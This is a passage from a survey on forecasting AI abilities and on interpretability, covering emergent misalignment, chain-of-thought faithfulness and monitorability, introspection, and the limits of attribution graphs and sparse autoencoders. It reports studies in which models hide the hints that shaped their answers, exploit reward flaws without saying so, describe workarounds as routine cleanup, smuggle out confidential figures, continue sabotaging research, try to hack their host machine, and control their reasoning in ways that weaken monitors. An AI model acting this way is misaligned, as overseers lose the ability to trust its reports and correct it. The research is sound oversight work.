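Snell and colleagues try to forecast a particular ability using only models that do not have it yet. They rely on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, in this case on examples of the task. A model that can only guess when it sees a few examples in its prompt may do better than guessing after fine-tuning. The threshold therefore moves towards weaker models, and it moves further with more examples. Researchers can measure it for several amounts of data and extrapolate back to almost none. Snell and colleagues fit two formulas together:

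score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

*B* is the score from guessing and *E* is the loss at which the score begins to rise. *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they set *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted this "emergence law" to checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters and compared its predictions with the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. On all four tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. When they left out the better checkpoints, they could predict the threshold for MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to succeed, and for GSM8K with 3.9 times less. On the other two tests, the factor was only about 2.

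A factor of four is useful but small. GPT-3 has more than 13 times as many parameters as the next-largest version. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted scores across a thousandfold increase in computation, but only for abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree. Snell and colleagues tested their own predictions on larger models that already existed. Their one prediction about a model that did not exist was that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve problems from a difficult programming test at around 325 billion parameters. They could not check it because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion.

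Snell and colleagues do not know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Distinguishing these possibilities would require looking inside the model, which the method does not do. The method also needs training examples of the ability, so it cannot be used to predict one that nobody has thought of.

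### Behaviours that appear because more people use a model

Something a model has never done in testing may happen after its release even though the model is the same, simply because it receives billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such cases. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it is tiny. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests *n* increases. If *p* is the highest probability one should expect among *n* requests, then approximately

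−log *p* = *c* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *b* and *c* are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in ten thousand. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The formula then predicts an exponent of about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, which is a probability of nearly 2%.

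Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. In their main series of tests, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will receive later, and it needs good estimates of very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) obtains these estimates with less computation by steering a model towards harmful answers and correcting for the steering.

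### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

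Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested the effect of strengthening each one. The feature with the largest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

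This suggests an explanation for the leap from cars to bank robbery. The original model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Strengthening a character who gives harmful advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, which reduces the loss, but it also brings out the character's other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. A search of a million web documents for the source of these features found many stories about villains and domination.

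The toxic persona feature can also give a warning of misalignment that a behavioural test misses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the feature was already much more active, but the models gave no misaligned answers in the test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers had found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, which they acknowledge made the task relatively easy. The warning also concerned the effect of more bad data rather than the same model's later behaviour.

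It is not clear how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and reports that larger models were generally worse affected. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so the problem is not limited to very large models. The 2026 study also found that models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and that stopping training early usually prevented the problem.

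Forecasters may not need internal features. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how strongly and how broadly a fine-tuning dataset encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combined these ratings with how often the behaviour usually emerges and how prone the original model is to it. Given one case in which fine-tuning caused a failure and one in which it did not, the method rated the failure as the riskier about 80% of the time, even for new datasets and for more capable models than it had learned from. Leading models asked to estimate the risk directly were right 48% to 65% of the time. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in conversation. Still, internal features would have to predict failures better than this method to justify the extra work of finding them.

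### Forecasts made in advance

Barez and colleagues warn that researchers have found nearly all internal early warnings by looking back. Someone who already knows when an ability appeared can search the earlier checkpoints for something that changed first. Some of a network's many internal quantities will fit by chance, and searching only the runs where the ability appeared can't show how often a signal gives a false alarm. The progress measures for grokking have this weakness, and so do the known uses of the local learning coefficient. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports useful features that form gradually before a network suddenly masters a task, even when it never sees the same example twice. This suggests that early warning may be possible outside grokking, but to test it properly, researchers have to make the prediction before they know the result.

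*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) forecast when small transformers would become able to copy repeated sequences. Howe trained 30 networks with identical settings but different seeds and measured how well the previous-token head, on which induction heads depend, was working in each. An alarm was issued when the measure passed a fixed level. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the networks later acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The alarms typically came 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the way to the event. A rule based on the network's loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

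Howe then fixed the rule in a public record before training any new networks. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of the 10 trained on a new artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in networks that could not acquire the ability because they had only one layer or were trained on data with no repetitions.

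Howe also tried to make the rule fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn to copy. Requiring an early sign in the network's behaviour as well removed these false alarms. Changing the learning rate or the amount of data per step stretched the delay to more than twice its length, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one:

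time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If an alarm went off at step 5,000, the ability should then appear around step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed the range before testing it on five networks with a new learning rate, and it held for all five.

This is the best evidence so far that knowledge of a mechanism can give advance warning of an ability, but it is narrow. It comes from one author, who registered the predictions in a personal repository, and it covers one ability in two-layer networks. Above all, researchers already knew from years of work which attention head to watch. They have no such knowledge about most of the abilities that worry them, and a company that trains one frontier model at a time has no collection of failed runs for measuring false alarms.

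Nobody appears to have published a comparable forecast for a large model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026) had language models forecast the course of training runs from the runs' records. The models predicted rewards in reinforcement learning better than standard curve fitting did, but still poorly, and they could not reliably identify failing runs in advance. Such forecasts have not yet been tested on runs still in progress.

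## Do explanations of outputs match the processing inside?

It is usually hard to check whether an explanation is faithful because nobody knows what produced the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 is one of the few exceptions. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model computed the answer and also asked it how it had done so.

### Two accounts of one sum

The researchers asked for the sum in one word, and the model answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1) to make 9.

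The attribution graph for "95" looks different, with one pathway for rough size and another for the last digit. In the first, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The pathways then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

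| Part of the task | The model's explanation | The attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| Link between the digits | carry the 1 | none found |
| Tens digit | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | the whole sum is near 92 |

The two accounts agree on one point, since the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. But the explanation describes working through the columns in order, while the graph shows two calculations running in parallel, with no carrying.

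There is good evidence that the last-digit pathway affects what the model writes. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in some texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

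Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation and the calculation differ because the model learned them separately. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying the one, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced correct answers. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the calculation, so the two could differ without the model trying to deceive anyone.

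People often draw too strong a conclusion from this example. The graph covers only one prompt, and a carrying step could be hidden in the processing that the method does not explain. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach 95. Finally, "How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification, and carrying the one is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95.

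Other models may add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring gives its size, and its angle gives information such as its last digit. If the spring makes a full turn every 10 numbers, each increase of 1 adds 36 degrees. The last digit 6 is then at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles in this way, much as the small network in the grokking study did. If asked how it added, such a model would probably also describe carrying the one.

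A model's explanation can also be right about the main cause. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph did contain features for preeclampsia, although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, which would fit bile duct or gallbladder disease. The explanation therefore named a real cause of the answer, though it left out most of the processing.

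### Tests of saliency maps and attribution scores

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested post-hoc methods that produce maps highlighting the influential parts of an image. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network's processing should change. In another test, they trained a network on images with random labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

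Some methods passed, including plain gradients, which are based on tiny changes to each pixel. Others failed, including Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but a simple edge detector produces similar pictures without using the classifier at all.

Researchers have since found faults in the test itself. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that a map of meaningless noise can do well on it, since noise also changes when the weights do. They also showed that strongly active parts of the lower layers tend to keep their influence after the layers above them are randomised, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs that year. One averages the maps over many slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise.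 The other randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex. Failing the improved tests badly is reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes may still be wrong about a particular image.

Another problem is that the methods contradict one another. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tables, text and images. One of their measures is

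agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists / *k*

If one explanation method lists income, age and debt as the three most important facts about a loan applicant, and another lists income, postcode and savings, they agree on one fact out of three. Krishna and colleagues found that such disagreements were common. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered them at work and had no principled way to resolve them. Many relied on the method they liked best.

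The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the applicant with a background group. A loan applicant who receives a single list can't tell which of these it measures.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorem covers methods that share two properties with Shapley's rule: the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and the credits for a sum of two models equal the sums of the credits for each model. It also assumes that the model may have a complicated shape, as neural networks do.

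A model with a single input shows why this causes trouble. Suppose that it scores loan applicants on income alone, gives one applicant 60, and gives 40 on average. The credit for income must then be 60 − 40 = 20. But the score might be rising with income at that point, or it might have peaked earlier and be falling. The credit is 20 either way, so it cannot tell the applicant whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for questions like this, no rule for reading the credits can guarantee

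share of true "yes" cases identified + share of true "no" cases identified > 1

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1. The result concerns the worst case, so the credits may still be informative about many real models. It does not apply to a model known to be a simple weighted sum, because such a model's slope is the same everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. To find out whether a higher income would help, one can raise the income and see how the output changes. This works well, but it means giving up on using one set of scores for every question. It also shows only how the output responds to the input.

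### Whether models admit to using a hint

Another kind of explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply about carrying the one, this text can affect the answer, because the model processes it while producing later tokens. Many users therefore take it for a record of how the model reached its answer.

Early experiments cast doubt on whether models' explanations of their outputs match the processing inside. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the correct answer to every solved example was option A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

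*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports a larger test on models trained to reason at length. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one option. The six kinds of hint included a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and the code of a grading program that revealed the answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested option, corrected for switches that would have happened by chance, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

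Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, did so 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the rate as less than 20%, which fits many of the individual settings but is lower than either average. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The Anthropic team also trained a model in artificial settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. This is more worrying than the results with hints, because reading the reasoning would be an obvious way to catch such behaviour.

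Results from later tests vary a good deal. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes two. One covered three reasoning models and found them much more faithful than ordinary models, though it used only hints that appeal to the user's opinion. In the other, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little, since DeepSeek-R1 could look almost completely faithful or unfaithful depending on the hints used.

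What a model writes in its reasoning can also differ from what it tells the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in open models. Someone who reads only the final answer may miss an influence that appears only in the reasoning.

These tests detect an omission by observing outputs, but they do not show what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues traced a few examples inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it cannot calculate on its own, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, the model had worked backwards to 0.8 from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

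The researchers tested this by changing the suggestion, and the model produced reasoning that arrived at the new number. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the model could compute it, and always gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. The written reasoning looked equally sound in both cases. Without a suggestion, the model sometimes claimed to have used a calculator for the cosine, although it had none and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers knew what to look for in these cases, so an auditor who didn't would have a harder task.

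### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

Hint tests may make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Recognising that a professor prefers option C, for example, takes very little processing. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps for each token. If a hard problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them when it produces later tokens, which makes the text part of the calculation.

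Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in a 2025 post called *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. They repeated the Anthropic experiment with clues that were hard to decode. When the model had to write out the steps to use a clue, its reasoning almost always revealed that it had used the clue. This is the best answer to the hint experiments, since a dangerous plan would probably take more thought than following a professor's opinion.

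Researchers can also measure how much an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then had Claude models continue from the altered text. If an answer stays the same after mistakes are inserted, the reasoning probably wasn't producing it. The effect varied widely between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also inserts errors and tracks their effects, and argues that the difficulty of the task determines whether the reasoning matters. On this view, a model may need its written reasoning for a hard proof but hardly use it for an easy sum.

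Text that a model needs to reach its answer can still be incomplete. The model may write down the intermediate results it needs but leave out why it chose that approach or why it favoured one conclusion from the start. In the square root example, both the calculation and the text were correct. In the cosine example, the multiplication was also correct, but the account of where the 0.8 came from was dishonest.

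Many users do not need a complete account of the model's processing. A pupil who wants to understand why 36 + 59 is 95 learns more from the school method than from features for "near 92", and can apply that method to any other sum. Faithfulness matters for questions about the model itself, such as whether it will still add correctly when the numbers are longer, whether a user's opinion influenced its answer, or whether it detected that it was being tested. A correct argument for the answer can mislead people who are asking these questions.

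### Models that write less of their reasoning down

The defence of written reasoning depends on models needing to write their reasoning down, and the leading models of 2026 need to do so less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, reports that Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models when testers stop it from reasoning in writing. According to the card, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, also solves more problems than its predecessors without writing its reasoning down.

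OpenAI also measures monitorability, which is how well an observer can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and answers a question such as whether a hint influenced the answer or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is

share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor's score is the share of real cases it detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything detects every real case but scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones. Monitorability is a more practical standard than faithfulness because reasoning can be incomplete and still contain enough information for monitoring.

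Without any pressure to hide its reasoning, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter or missing reasoning, and on several tests the gap largely closed when both models wrote long reasoning. That is consistent with METR's argument. But on two tests Astra still did worse at equal length. In one, a set of health questions, information added by the testers changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workarounds as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described them as bypassing a constraint.

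However, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor. In two tests, this was because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. The improvement in another test is less reassuring, because it came from Astra being worse at hiding the confidential figures that both models smuggled out.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes while it thinks. Testers asked models to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and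 a ceramic mug by the window, then answered correctly. The text plainly had nothing to do with how the model found the answer. But recalling a name takes few steps, so this does not mean that Astra could solve a long problem while writing about something unrelated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that the model conceals necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

OpenAI does not know why this control increased. Its researchers are fairly confident that they did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning directly, which would be the obvious cause. The control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve tasks without writing out reasoning. OpenAI had earlier tracked monitorability during the training of two other models, o3 and GPT-5.1, and found no serious loss on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the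 reasoning had become shorter and monitoring less reliable, and these exceptions now look more important than the average.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has similarly written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post about the release.

A related concern with Anthropic's models is that their actions can depart from their written reasoning. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* summarises a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from 2026. Testers started the model partway through a task in which it had apparently already begun to undermine research. It continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it continued, its reasoning and outputs were much more likely to conflict than theirs were. The situation was artificial and the rates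 are low, but an investigator would most want to rely on the written reasoning in such cases.

### What models can report about themselves

If a model's explanations imitate human ones, as when it describes carrying the one, then asking it about its own workings should be of little use. Barez and colleagues list the opposite idea among the core hypotheses of research on model internals. This privileged access hypothesis holds that a model has some access to its own internal states that an outside observer lacks.

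One test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as what the second letter of their reply would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, though it should have had no advantage if it had learned only from the examples. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting a long reply.

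Jack Lindsey used a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey found the direction that represents a concept in a model's activations, added it while the model was processing an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The experimenter therefore knew the right answer, which is usually unknown when a model reports on itself. After Lindsey injected the direction for text in capital letters, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own words.

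Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injected concept, it never claimed to notice one, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses. This is good evidence that models can sometimes report on their internal states but can't be relied on to do so. Adding a direction by hand is also unlike anything that happens in ordinary use, and noticing a strange thought is easier than describing the steps of a calculation.

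In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When they also added the direction for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. It seems to have checked its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word, which is a real form of self-monitoring. But the reason it gave was false, because the researchers had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

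Models also have mechanisms that track whether they can answer a question, and these can fail in a similar way. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. This reply came from "can't answer" features, which are active by default and are switched off by features for familiar names, although its wording suggests a failed search. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin at random, sometimes chess.

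The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers inhibited the features for known answers, the model eventually declined to reply. The model's statements about its own knowledge therefore reflect something internal, but this is partly the familiarity of a name rather than the presence of the fact.

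## How much of a large model has been explained from the inside?

The explanation of the Batkin reply is one of Anthropic's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and it depends on their judgement of what counts as insight. The cases they published are ones that worked, which they call a biased sample.

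The graphs gave insight into a quarter of the prompts, but the researchers write that even these successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers may also find a mechanism on some prompts but not on similar ones. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, so it seems to have planned the rhyme. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

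### How complete an attribution graph is

Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with readable features and measured how well the resulting replacement model imitated the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time without error correction. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

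The researchers use two scores for individual graphs. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that does not come from error nodes, which represent what the transcoder missed. The replacement score counts only influence that they can trace all the way from the prompt to the output. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because the losses compound at each step along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, researchers can trace 0.8² = 64% of the influence back over two steps and 0.8⁴ = 41% over four.

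Pruning a graph to make it readable lowers its completeness further. These are the figures for one graph of how a model completes an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

On some prompts the method fails altogether. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, disguised with misspellings and random capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers often use unusual text on purpose.

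The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to particular positions, as in the question about the end of the Second World War. The team found that this omission made the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. For example, when a text mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after "Aunt", the graph traced the model's answer to the earlier "Sally" but missed the matching step that induction heads perform. One remedy would be to trace attention to pairs of features, one at each position, but an average token has about 235 active features, which makes some 55,000 pairs for every two positions.

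Finally, the graphs show only active features, but inactive ones can matter too, such as the "can't answer" features, which are inactive when a name is familiar. The researchers found those features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, they would have had to search millions of inactive features for the few that mattered.

### Where sparse autoencoders fail

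Attribution graphs can only be as good as their features. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders find features in similar ways, and they share several faults that Barez and colleagues describe in autoencoders. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may be dead, meaning they almost never activate. Others duplicate one another. These faults waste capacity but are fairly easy to detect.

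Feature splitting is harder to deal with. An autoencoder with more features tends to divide one broad feature into several narrow ones. This can help, as when a feature for the word "bank" splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". But it can also hide the concept a researcher is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

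In feature absorption, a general feature fails to become active because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. For example, a feature for words that start with S may be silent on the word "short". The sparsity penalty makes this likely. Suppose that the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the rest of the word. The autoencoder can use a separate feature for each, or a single "short" feature that points between them:

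two features: penalty = λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

one combined feature: penalty = λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Two separate features and one combined feature both reproduce the activations perfectly, but the combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Anyone who uses the "starts with S" feature as a detector will then miss "short". A feature used to detect deception could have similar gaps.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. In theory, an autoencoder can recover a model's true features, if it has any, when their directions are nearly perpendicular, but in a large language model they probably aren't. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat a list of features as one valid approximation among several. Some researchers have fine-tuned a language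 model together with its autoencoder to keep the directions apart, which makes the features easier to recover but also changes the model.

The readability of the features is also hard to judge. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls the results so far inconclusive, because some studies find features easier to interpret than neurons and others find them unstable. Common measures of interpretability can give good scores even to features from a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what the model learned.

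Features might still be useful if they helped people detect or change a model's behaviour. The 2025 paper *AxBench* found that simple baselines steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. A reply argued that autoencoders can outperform those baselines, so the result may depend on how researchers choose and use the features. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use features for tasks such as lie detection have generally done no better than simpler methods.

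The blog also describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to detect that an action was too risky. The features' labels may have been correct, but they did not show what role the features played.

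### Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread much of the evidence. Cammarata had helped create the earlier view by co-authoring a 2020 paper about InceptionV1. One example in the paper was a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, apparently because the network had packed two unrelated concepts together.

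Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

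Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron first responds to one thing during training and then branches out to related things. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, includes another example, a neuron in a leading model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, both turned out to contain "pr" words.

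This differs from superposition, in which a network overlaps unrelated features because they rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study neurons directly and would not need an autoencoder to untangle them. These are the figures behind the claim:

| Model | Year | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | neurons whose activity a written description predicted well | 1.7% of 307,200 |
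| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | neurons with one main meaning | about 70% of a random sample of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a single neuron can count twice. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, another 7% or so of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

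The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the rise from one to the other does not measure progress. In 2023, OpenAI researchers including Cammarata had GPT-4 describe each neuron and then predict, from the description alone, how active the neuron would be on each token. The 1.7% are neurons for which the correlation between predicted and real activity was above 0.7, so the description accounted for at least about half of the variation. The new figures count neurons that have one main meaning, even if a description of that meaning would predict their activity poorly. The 90% also comes from a much larger and newer model. The fairest comparison is between the two figures for GPT-2 XL, but both the standard and the tools changed between them. Sample size matters much less, since chance would typically shift a 70% result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points.

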